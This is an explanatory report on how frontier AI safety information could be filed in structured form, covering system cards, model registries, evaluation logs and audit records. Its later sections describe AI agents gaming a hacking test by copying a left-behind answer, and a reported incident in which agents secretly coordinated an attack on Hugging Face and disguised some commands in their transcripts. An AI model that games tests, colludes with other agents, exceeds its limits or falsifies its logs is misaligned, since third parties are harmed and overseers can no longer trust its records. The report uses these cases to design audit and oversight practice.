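Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat propose a software engineering approach, in which software assembles the system card each time a company builds a new version of its product. The software collects version numbers from the model registry, settings from the safeguard files and known hazards from the issue tracker. It checks the result against a JSON schema, signs it so that others can detect tampering, and turns it into a web page. A customer's software can also read the card and block an update if, for example, a hazard has no recorded fix or the safeguards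 have gone back to an older version.

Having the build system record the settings would have prevented many of the mismatches in today's system cards, because nobody would copy them by hand. It helps little with judgements, since a build system can record which safeguard file it loaded but can't determine whether the remaining risk is "low". Red Hat's first card was for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its subscribers, which is much simpler to document than a new frontier model.

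The other candidates cover a narrower range of information. Hugging Face lets people put a block of labelled metadata at the top of a model card, with entries such as licence, languages, training datasets, parent model and test scores. This works well for filtering a catalogue of models, but most of the entries are optional, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that more than half of the site's repositories have incomplete documentation.

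SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for software inventories, which list a program's components so that companies can track security flaws and licences. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added an AI profile in version 3.0. The profile covers a model's training, limitations, metrics and energy use, and has a safety-risk field with four values: serious, high, medium and low. Anthropic's "very low" isn't one of them, so someone converting the two Opus cards would probably enter "low" for both, and the converted records wouldn't show the change. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can include a model card with test metrics, confidence intervals, intended uses and known limits. Version 1.6 added a way to record claims with evidence for and against them, which is useful for safety conclusions.

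| Design | Made for | Strongest at | What a frontier safety report would need to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cards | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Linking risks to the people affected and the measures taken | Dangerous-capability tests, thresholds, model snapshots |
| Red Hat's system cards | Software products that contain AI | Automatic updates, hazard codes, changelogs | Risk ratings, reasoning, release decisions |
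| Hugging Face metadata | Finding and choosing models | Basic facts about a model and its origins | Safeguard settings, threats, evidence links |
| SPDX AI profile | Software inventories | Components, licences and origins | A suitable risk scale, thresholds, test conditions |
| CycloneDX | Software inventories | Components, metrics, claims with evidence | Shared definitions of thresholds, snapshots and safeguards |

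All five would need extending, and each developer could then add its own fields with its own meanings. A regulator would do better to publish a small schema for frontier models and reuse the existing parts that work. It could use SPDX or CycloneDX for the components and Red Hat's method for filling in settings. The linked data of AI Cards would suit the connections between threats, safeguards and evidence, if the regulator has staff who can query it.

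### Recording developers' choices

Some of the most important facts in a safety report are decisions that look like technical details. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers in Astra's biology test. Martino Lena (2026) uses this policy as an example in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* and considers it defensible. The policy favors overestimating what the model can do over missing a danger, but nothing in the card identifies it as that kind of choice.

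Her second example also comes from the Astra card. OpenAI found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests wouldn't settle whether that was acceptable. Her third example is a business decision. Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators inside the company.

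Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring a released product. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it under the matching point in the taxonomy. The office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could see which companies usually make the same choices and which one is the exception, and ask why. She suggests adding this to the next revision of the Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding documents and running its own tests. The AI Office could therefore follow up on an unconvincing answer.

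A schema could represent a choice as a short record of the step, the option chosen, the alternatives, the reason and the person or body that decided. For scoring choices, the record should also include the result under each alternative. For Astra's biology test, it would show 63% if refusals count as wrong, 86% if they are left out and 90% if they count as correct. Readers who disagreed with OpenAI's scoring choice could then use another figure.

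The taxonomy would show where a company owed an explanation, though the company could still give a bland one. It could miss choices that the regulator hadn't thought of, so it would need an "other" category and regular revision. It would be harder to apply to business decisions such as the one about Mythos 5.1, where a company may have several motives and not want to write them down.

### Public, confidential and hazardous fields

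Golpayegani and colleagues intend the visual summary of an AI Card to leave out sensitive details, but the card links to a data layer that can contain them. A developer that copied this design without access controls could publish details in the machine-readable data that it had left out of the summary. Each field therefore needs its own access label.

A safety report needs more categories than "public" and "secret", because there are two main reasons for secrecy. Confidential facts, such as the size of a training run, could hurt the company if a competitor saw them, while hazardous facts, such as a prompt that gets past the safeguards, could help attackers hurt other people. Officials who review a company's finances don't need to see jailbreaks, so hazardous material should go to a smaller group through a separate channel. Sidhpurwala and colleagues similarly propose publishing the design,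 the test methods and the general hazards, and giving red-team prompts and filter thresholds only to trusted recipients.

They also suggest generating an internal card and a public one from the same data. The software might drop the restricted fields from the public copy, and readers then wouldn't know that anything is missing. It should instead keep those fields and replace their values. The two copies for the invented Heron 2 might look like this.

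| Field | Public copy | Regulator's copy |
|---|---|---|
| tasks_solved | 18 | 18 |
| spent_on_testing | Withheld: confidential; trade secret; review 2027-06-02 | $40,000 |
| software_attacked | Withheld: hazardous; flaw not yet fixed; review 2026-09-01 | Held in restricted file RF-12 |

The review date matters because withheld information can become safe to publish. For example, the software's name may be harmless once its maker has fixed the flaw. The legal grounds for redaction vary between laws, so the reason should come from a list that the regulator maintains. Sometimes even a field's name reveals too much, for instance if it identifies a particular pathogen. The public copy could then show that the section has one withheld field without naming it.

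A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld value, which would let an auditor check later that nobody had altered it. A simple fingerprint can reveal the value if there are only a few possibilities. If the permitted values are "on", "off" and "partial", anyone can calculate the three fingerprints and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer has to mix a secret random number into the value before calculating the fingerprint, and keep that number for the auditor.

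### When harmless fields reveal a secret

A developer that labels fields one at a time misses what they reveal together. Suppose Heron 2's 40 hacking tasks fall into three groups, and the developer withholds the result for one of them, power-grid controls.

| Group | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 15 | 9 |
| Office networks | 17 | 8 |
| Power-grid controls | 8 | Withheld |
| Total | 40 | 18 |

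Heron 2 solved one of the power-grid tasks, which readers can work out by subtracting 9 and 8 from 18. They can find Astra's 16 refusals on the biology test with the same kind of arithmetic. That fact is harmless, but readers could find it even if OpenAI didn't state it.

Facts that are reasonable to publish separately can be more dangerous when combined. Suppose a changelog records that version 4 of Heron's safeguards stops people from getting chemistry instructions by asking for them as fiction, and a product page lists one cloud company as still offering Heron 2 with version 3. An attacker who reads both learns a trick and where it still works. Shared codes make such facts easier to combine, because they exist to help software match records.

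Removing the codes from public files would make the attacker's job harder, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of structured filing. It's usually better to change when information is published or how detailed it is. The developer could hold back the changelog entry until every product has version 4. It could also withhold a second group's score, or give the total as a range, so that nobody can find the withheld score by subtraction. Before publishing, its staff should combine the new public fields with older filings and product pages, and try to work out the withheld values. Only the regulator can run this check on several companies' confidential filings, and it should do so before releasing statistics based on them.

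### A national model registry

Someone has to issue the codes and keep the records. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments run registries of frontier models, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's database that tracks medical devices by identifier, model and version. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic, collaborated on the paper.

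McKernon and colleagues want developers to have to register a model before deploying it. The registry would be confidential and rely mainly on information that developers already have. Each entry would describe the company, the model's size and architecture, the computing power and data used in training, its security, any test results and how the company monitors it after release. Companies that use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, and developers that failed to comply would face fines based on their turnover. The government couldn't use registration to approve or reject a model, as it could with a licence.

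Two of their ideas for reducing paperwork would cause problems for safety records. First, developers could group models into families and maintain details only for the most capable model on each key measure. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, so Opus 5 might not get a detailed entry. Yet the two models have different safeguards. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks Fable 5 from doing so. Second, developers would have to confirm or update their entries only twice a year. But Anthropic released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 within 60 days of each other and changed its alignment rating in between.

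A registry could avoid both problems by keeping a very short entry for every model version and deployed system, with a code, a release date, the developer's name and links to the current safety records. Developers could still use one longer technical description for a whole model family. They would update the short entry whenever they changed a model, its safeguards or a risk rating, and confirm the rest twice a year. The codes and dates could be public even if the other details stayed confidential, so that researchers, auditors and customers could refer to the same version.

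## Recording evaluation results and test logs

A registry can link to a model's test results, but a model name, a test name and a score don't always identify one result. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Both scores are correct, but they would appear to contradict each other in a database that recorded only the model name, test name and score.

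ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and goals by playing. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both scores on launch day and explained that they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a test by showing the model each task, passing on its answers and controlling what the model can carry over between steps. These fields, based on ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, would distinguish the two results.

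| Field | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| test | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set |
| published | 2026-09-03 | 2026-09-03 |
| harness | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| carried_forward | Notes the model chose to keep | Hidden reasoning, with long conversations compacted |
| reasoning_effort | Maximum | High |
| cost | About $26,000 | $18,817 |
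| score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A full record would also give codes for the exact model version and harness version, and any limit on moves or spending.

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning effort did. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. A record that listed the effort but not the harness would make it look as though less reasoning improved Astra's score.

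People soon made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's results, so Sol would presumably also score higher under the Provider Adapter. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9%.

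The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so its score of 62.7% is better for comparing developers. The 99.9% score is more useful to a regulator who wants to know the most that Astra can do, since a determined user would presumably choose the harness that works best.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an older example of the same problem. Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, and again the testers had used different harnesses.

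Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One program calculates it as e^(L/T), where L is the model's total prediction error and T is the number of tokens in the text. Another divides by the number of words, W, instead, giving e^(L/W). On the same text, with the same total error, Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 from the first program and 8.79 from the second.

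### What Every Eval Ever stores

Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever to keep such details with the score. It consists of a JSON schema, converters and a public database on Hugging Face. Each test run gets one record. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, gathered from 31 reporting formats.

| Part of the run record | What it holds | Required? |
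|---|---|---|
| Source | Who supplied the result, how they relate to the developer, and whether it comes from a test run or a document | Yes |
| Testing software | Name and version | Yes, but the version can be "unknown" |
| Model | Name and standard code; the service or software that ran it | Name and code only |
| Results | Test, source of the questions, score, whether lower is better, uncertainty | All but the uncertainty |
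| Generation settings | Temperature, length limit, tools and similar settings | No |
| Link to the question file | Location, number of rows and a checksum to detect changes | No |

The question file has one line per question. Each line holds the prompt, the correct answer, the model's output and the score. It can also give the number of tokens, the time taken and any error, such as a refusal or timeout. If the model uses tools during the test, the line contains the whole exchange, including each tool call. A code links each line to its run, and a second code can link it to a particular score within that run.

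The schema could separate the two Astra results because the testing software is a required field, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will enter the settings. The database's converter for ARC Prize's leaderboard, as Batzner and colleagues described it before Astra's release, keeps the score and costs and standardizes the model's name. Unless someone has added the harness since then, the database would list the two results with different scores and costs but no explanation for the difference.

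The schema also has no field for safeguards. A developer would have to describe them under "additional details", where each contributor can use different words. A regulator adopting the schema would need to add a safeguards field with a fixed set of values.

Batzner and colleagues require so little because most existing results would fail a stricter standard. On average across the 31 formats, 23% of a format's records included a temperature. Of all records, 98% didn't identify the service that ran the model. Accepting partial records makes sense for researchers collecting what others have published, but a regulator can ask developers for more.

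The database handles conflicting scores well. It keeps both LLaMA scores, and nobody can edit a record after the maintainers accept it. The maintainers plan to mark faulty records as superseded. If OpenAI had filed its HealthBench scores for Astra this way, readers could still see the scores it replaced.

### Inspect logs and what conversion can change

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, writes a log for each run. Batzner and colleagues describe the log's main parts.

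| Part of the log | What it stores |
|---|---|
| eval | Task, question set, model, software versions and generation settings |
| plan | The steps that the software followed to get answers from the model |
| results | Overall scores from each scoring method |
| stats | Start and finish times, and summary counts |
| samples | A full trace of each question |
| reductions | The reduced scores for each question, which the converter uses to settle the final one |

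Converting a log to Every Eval Ever involves interpreting its contents as well as renaming fields. One log might list the model as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", which shows that the tester reached it through Microsoft's Azure service. The converter can find a more exact name in the model's output and enter "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". It also uses the messages to identify the type of test. If they include output from a tool, it classes the test as agentic, meaning that the model acted through tools. When another model marked the answers, the converter can also keep that model's name and its marking instructions.

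The project has converters for two other widely used harnesses. HELM spreads a run over several files, and if the optional summary statistics file is missing, the converted record may have no overall score. The other, lm-eval-harness, saves individual questions only if the tester turns that on.

Converting results with missing scores can cause serious errors. If lm-eval-harness has no numeric score for a question, its converter enters 0 and marks the answer as wrong. The Inspect converter instead compares the answer with the reference answer and creates a score that Inspect never gave. In a test of weapons knowledge, counting unscored questions as wrong would make a model look safer than it is. A regulator's converter should record missing scores as "not scored" and label every inferred value.

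### How Evaluation Cards organises the results

Few people want to read run records, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer on top of them for researchers and policymakers. The layer combines records from Every Eval Ever with machine-generated descriptions of benchmarks and basic facts about models. To decide what readers need, the team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people in technical and policy roles.

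Each score has a path of up to five levels. Someone who reads that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can use the path to find out which test that was.

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
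| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path separates results that share a name but come from different tests or parts of a test. It doesn't separate the two Astra scores, which have the same benchmark, question set and metric, because it has no level for the harness. To tell those scores apart, readers have to rely on the four signals that Evaluation Cards calculates from the records.

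The reproducibility signal covers the settings someone would need to repeat the test. For an ordinary test these are the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the maximum number of tokens. An agentic test also needs the harness, the plan and the limits on the run. Let p be 1 for a filled field and 0 for an empty one. The formula is

G = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

so one empty field is enough to make G equal 1, which triggers a warning. This is a low bar. It leaves out the hardware and the random seed, and the software doesn't check whether the values are right.

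Reporting completeness is the average over 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Most fields score 0 or 1. If a field has four sub-items and two are filled, it scores 0.5. A high C means the paperwork is thorough, even if the test is poor.

The card shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together produced a result, and whether anyone else has reported it, but it gives no overall score for provenance. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark, taken from the machine-generated description.

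To check whether scores are comparable, the software takes the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same model, benchmark and metric, and divides it by the full range of the metric. It gives a warning if the result is above 0.05. It runs this check once across different setups used by the same tester and again across different testers. For Astra, the result is (99.9 − 62.7) / 100 = 0.372, well over the threshold. The harness could then be listed on the card as a likely reason, if somebody had recorded it.

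The threshold does not allow for chance. In the invented Heron 2 example, solving three more of the 40 hacking tasks would raise the score by 7.5 points and trigger the warning, though a second run could easily differ by that much. The written formula for different testers is also flawed. It groups testers by their relationship to the developer, so two outside organisations would count as one. Reuel and colleagues evidently count organisations separately in practice, since they compare scores for Llama 3.2 from Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact (20.9% and 61.8% on the same test). The formula would need correcting before anyone copied it into a regulation.

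Readers can see the same records in two modes. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators and other non-specialists. If the settings are missing, it displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Research mode lists the missing fields by name, the settings that differ between conflicting scores, and the scoring details. For Astra, a researcher would want to see the harness and reasoning effort, while a policymaker might need only a one-sentence warning that the two scores came from different setups.

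Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or pass marks in either mode because they worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good test. The people they interviewed mostly liked the tool, but the researchers recruited them through their own networks and have not yet done systematic usability testing.

### What the survey found

Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 48,698 of these (96.5%) lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

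Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, which was often not the developer. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 95.5% of models had results only from outsiders. Developers were the sole source most often for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and least often for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

Both developers and outside evaluators had reported 180 pairs. On average, developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic fields for these pairs, and outside evaluators had filled in 16.6%.

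Scores differed by more than the threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter (roughly 65 of 900), but they differed in 51.9% of the cases where at least two organisations had scores on the same metric (94 of 181). The first rate is probably lower because it includes pairs in which the organisations used different metrics, so their scores could not be compared.

These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than what testers recorded or published. The typical benchmark scored only 10.7% for completeness, or 3 out of 28 fields. Many of the 28 fields come from machine-generated descriptions, which were available for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. A benchmark with an excellent published manual could still score 11% because nobody had processed the manual.

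Every agentic result in the survey lacked the plan and limits, although Inspect logs contain both and the converter copies them. The most likely explanation is that few Inspect logs reached the database or that the information was lost on the way, rather than that testers never record a plan.

Something similar may explain the developers' 0.0%. A company could state the temperature in its system card, and a website that collects scores could copy the score without the temperature. One of the database's sources, LLM Stats, combines scores from many places. Batzner and colleagues mention links, prices and model details when they describe the converter for LLM Stats, but no generation settings. The survey is strong evidence that settings aren't passed on with scores, but much weaker evidence that developers never disclose them.

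Naming errors also affect the counts. Evaluation Cards has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and different labels for the same test. In manual checks, it identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it splits one benchmark in two, a result with two reporters can be counted as two results with one reporter each. That could inflate the 98.2% figure, though probably not enough to change the overall conclusion.

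The disagreement counts look less stable. In their discussion of MMLU-Pro, Reuel and colleagues mention 6 models with conflicting scores from different parties, but a picture of the tool's comparison shows 82 out of 172. Whatever the reason for the difference, a regulator should decide how to group results before publishing a disagreement rate for any company.

### STREAM, Eval Factsheets and EvalCards

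Several other reporting designs have similar names but describe different things.

| Design | What it describes | Where it would fit in a filing |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in a model report | The section on those dangers |
| Eval Factsheets | How one test works | A description filed once for each edition of a test |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many tests | A summary for readers |
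| Evaluation Cards | Published results from many sources | A regulator's or researcher's database |

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is closest in subject to a frontier safety report. Reuel and colleagues class it as a partial reporting framework, because it covers one part of the evaluation process and doesn't store data from test runs. A developer could use it to decide what to write about a biology test, and include a run record with the settings and scores.

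*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for documenting the test rather than the model. It has 27 questions, some mandatory, under five headings: who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how far people can trust it. The last heading covers problems such as contamination and variation between runs. The form also records the test's purpose, since a test built for quick feedback during training may be a poor basis for a release decision. In the Heron 2 record, the code "netint-1.2" could point to a completed factsheet, so the company wouldn't have to explain the test again for every model.

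An EvalCard is a short summary of one model. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and concludes that reports should be reproducible, easy to find and understand, and clear about who is responsible for them. Each card lists the languages and types of input tested, then the capability and safety scores with the metric and prompting method for each. It also has space for outside risk assessments. *EvalCards* calls for developers to provide a way to challenge a claim.

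The sample cards have large gaps, even for openly available models. The card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct has a single safety score, 80.6, with "N.A" for the metric. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety scores, and neither card has an outside risk assessment. "N.A" is ambiguous because it can mean that nobody reported a value or that the testers used another method.

### Should developers release full logs?

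The best argument for releasing logs is that averages can hide broken tests. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones question by question. On a reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia models contained blank answers, which scored zero. In the rerun, the same models gave answers and scored low but above zero. On another test, the two runs used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.

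A low average score can hide a failed test. If a server returned blank answers during a test of weapons knowledge, the developer might report a reassuring zero, but the logs would show the blank answers. Logs can also save outsiders the cost of rerunning a test, which would be about $19,000 to $26,000 for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Full logs contain the questions and usually the answers, so publishing them risks contaminating later models' training data. Bordes and colleagues note that hidden test sets prevent this but make results harder to reproduce. ARC Prize would have to replace its Semi-Private games if someone published complete recordings of Astra playing them.

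Some logs contain personal data. Bordes and colleagues raise privacy concerns about tests built from real-world use. Agentic tests add another risk because the log can include whatever the agent opened. If a tester gives an agent access to a real mailbox, the log may contain messages from people who never agreed to take part. Removing names isn't always enough to protect their privacy, since the content of a message can identify its sender.

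Hazardous content is the hardest to deal with. The log of a hacking task can contain a working attack if the model succeeds. In biology, the log of a helpful-only model may contain the information that safeguards are meant to block. The logs that matter most to a regulator are therefore often too dangerous to publish.

A developer can still publish a row for every question without the text. For Heron 2's hacking test, access might work like this.

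| Part of the log | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for each question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solved, failed, refused or not scored | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens, time and number of tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions and correct answers | After the test is retired, if harmless | Under an agreement | Yes |
| Model's answers and actions | Selected harmless examples | After removal of personal and hazardous content | Yes, with hazardous parts in a restricted file |

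Rows without text would have exposed both faults in the HELM results. A count of zero output tokens reveals a blank answer, and question codes that don't match reveal a different set of questions. Researchers could also estimate how hard each question is, since they only need to know which models got it right. Readers could count the refusals on Astra's biology test themselves and work out the score under each scoring rule.

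Every Eval Ever can calculate a code for each question from the text of the question and its answer, so two testers can confirm that they used the same question without showing it to each other. However, anyone who guesses the text could confirm the guess by calculating its code. Adding a secret number to the calculation would prevent this, as with the fingerprints of withheld values, but the codes would then match only if both testers had the same secret number. It would be simpler for the benchmark's owner to assign each question a random code and give the list to approved testers.

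Without the full log text, outsiders can't tell whether the scoring was fair or whether the model cheated. On a hacking task, "solved" could mean that Heron 2 found the flaw or that it found the answer in a file the testers had left behind. Somebody independent has to read the log to check. This is one reason to give auditors access to it even when the public gets only the rows.

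## Recording audit findings

An auditor who reads the log of Heron 2's hacking test has to record enough for someone else to check the work. Suppose the auditor finds that in three of the 18 tasks marked as solved, the model copied the answer from a file the testers had left on the machine. The audit record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry | Best form |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Result HR-0031 and its log, LG-7719; no other tests | Codes, with a written reason for what the audit leaves out |
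| Criteria | A task counts only if the model finds and exploits the flaw itself | Code for the rule and its version |
| Access granted | Full log; the company refused access to the test machine | One field per request: granted, partly granted or refused |
| Evidence examined | Logs of all 18 solved tasks and 5 of the 22 failed ones | Codes and counts |
| Tests performed | Six tasks rerun on the auditor's own machine | Codes for the new logs; prose on the method |
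| Findings | AF-1, AF-2 and AF-3: Heron 2 copied the answer | Prose, with a code for each case |
| Severity | Moderate: the score overstates the model's skill, but the release decision stands | Value from a defined scale; prose for the reason |
| Developer's response | Accepts AF-1 and AF-2, disputes AF-3 | Fixed value, plus the developer's own words |
| Status of each correction | AF-1 and AF-2: corrected in result HR-0058. AF-3: open, due 2026-12-01 | Fields with dates |

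Heron's schema counts a task as solved if any permitted try succeeds, and it doesn't mention copying. The company could reasonably defend its figure of 18 under that definition while the auditor rejects it under a stricter one. If the record left out the criteria, a reader couldn't tell whether they disagree about what happened or about what counts as solved.

The counts show how much the auditor checked. Nobody read the logs of the other 17 failed tasks, so the audit would have missed any successful attack there that the scoring software had marked as a failure.

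The access field should record whether the company refused access or the auditor never asked for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends that audit reports list and explain exclusions, including any denial of access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. It also recommends that companies get a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, and that readers can see the companies' objections and how the auditor dealt with them.

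Their list of contents for an audit report runs from scope and level of assurance to conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation. It has no entry for what the company did about the recommendations, so somebody has to keep adding to the record after the auditor finishes. Each change of status should be a new dated entry. Otherwise, a correction the company has postponed four times will look the same as one it has just promised.

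### Audit Cards and assurance levels

*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist of the context readers need to interpret an audit, covering the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. Existing reports particularly neglect the integrity of the process. Much of the information about integrity would fit in separate fields, such as who paid the auditor, who chose the scope and who could edit the report. Auditors would still need prose to explain why a method suits a particular risk. The checklist doesn't set a data format, so two auditors could complete every item with paragraphs that software can't compare.

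Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with safeguards on and off; some internal information | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | Already |
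| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the systems' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs and any process the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

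They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Some of the contributors work at organisations that assess AI models, and might expect more work if companies adopted the proposal.

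The level is easy to store as a field, but a conclusion can lose its meaning if software separates it from its conditions. One sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. If a database kept only "cyberattacks: no evidence", it would omit the evaluation's length and type of access, and readers could mistake the result of a limited search for general reassurance.

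An auditor can also be right about one system and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product and misses a riskier one.
- The company changes a filter or tool after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can steal the model from a poorly protected internal system.

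Fields can help most with the second problem. If the audit record includes codes for the model version, safeguards and product that the auditor examined, software can flag the conclusion for review when the developer files a new code for any of them. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to become invalid automatically after such changes, but nobody has agreed how big a change must be to invalidate one. The other three problems depend on how the parts of a company fit together, so an assessor has to explain in prose why the sample represents the whole.

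### What the METR investigators needed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two outside researchers from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

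The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Three people working eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds for each message, with no time left for the transcripts. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Software sorted the messages into categories so that the researchers could chart the activity hour by hour, but it couldn't reliably tell two of the categories apart, so the researchers merged them. They also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An outsider couldn't have done any of this with only a written summary from OpenAI.

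The messages were searchable but still hard to understand. The researchers first thought that a word the agents kept using meant a phase of a project, and they didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. A list of names and codes would have prevented the mistake, if OpenAI had been able to compile one.

The researchers also had to work with reconstructed times, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. After they pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set. An audit record should therefore identify the version of the data behind each finding, because a finding from the first visit might no longer hold with the data from the third.

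In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale, so that the transcript listed a different command from the one that ran. Auditors therefore need a second log from a system that the agents can't alter. Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging across a company's systems only at AAL-4, but even this short investigation could have benefited from it.

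OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR states that the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

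METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. *Audit Cards* asks auditors to report these facts about process, and METR deserves credit for including them.

This investigation doesn't fit any single assurance level well. The researchers' six days on site were shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is closer to the access expected at AAL-2. A record that lists each kind of access separately would be more informative than the level alone.

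METR thinks future investigations should also establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need training records as well as agents' messages.

### Following one security control through OSCAL

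OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) is a format used in cloud security to connect findings with requirements and corrections. The National Institute of Standards and Technology developed it with FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government. A control is a security requirement with its own code, such as AC-07, which covers unsuccessful login attempts. The following example shows how a fictional cloud service might handle this control.

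| Stage | OSCAL document | Entry for AC-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Catalogue | Limit how many times a user can fail to log in within a set period |
| Selection | Profile | This type of service must meet AC-07 |
| Implementation | System security plan | Lock an account after five failures in 15 minutes |
| Test | Assessment plan | Enter six wrong passwords on each login page |
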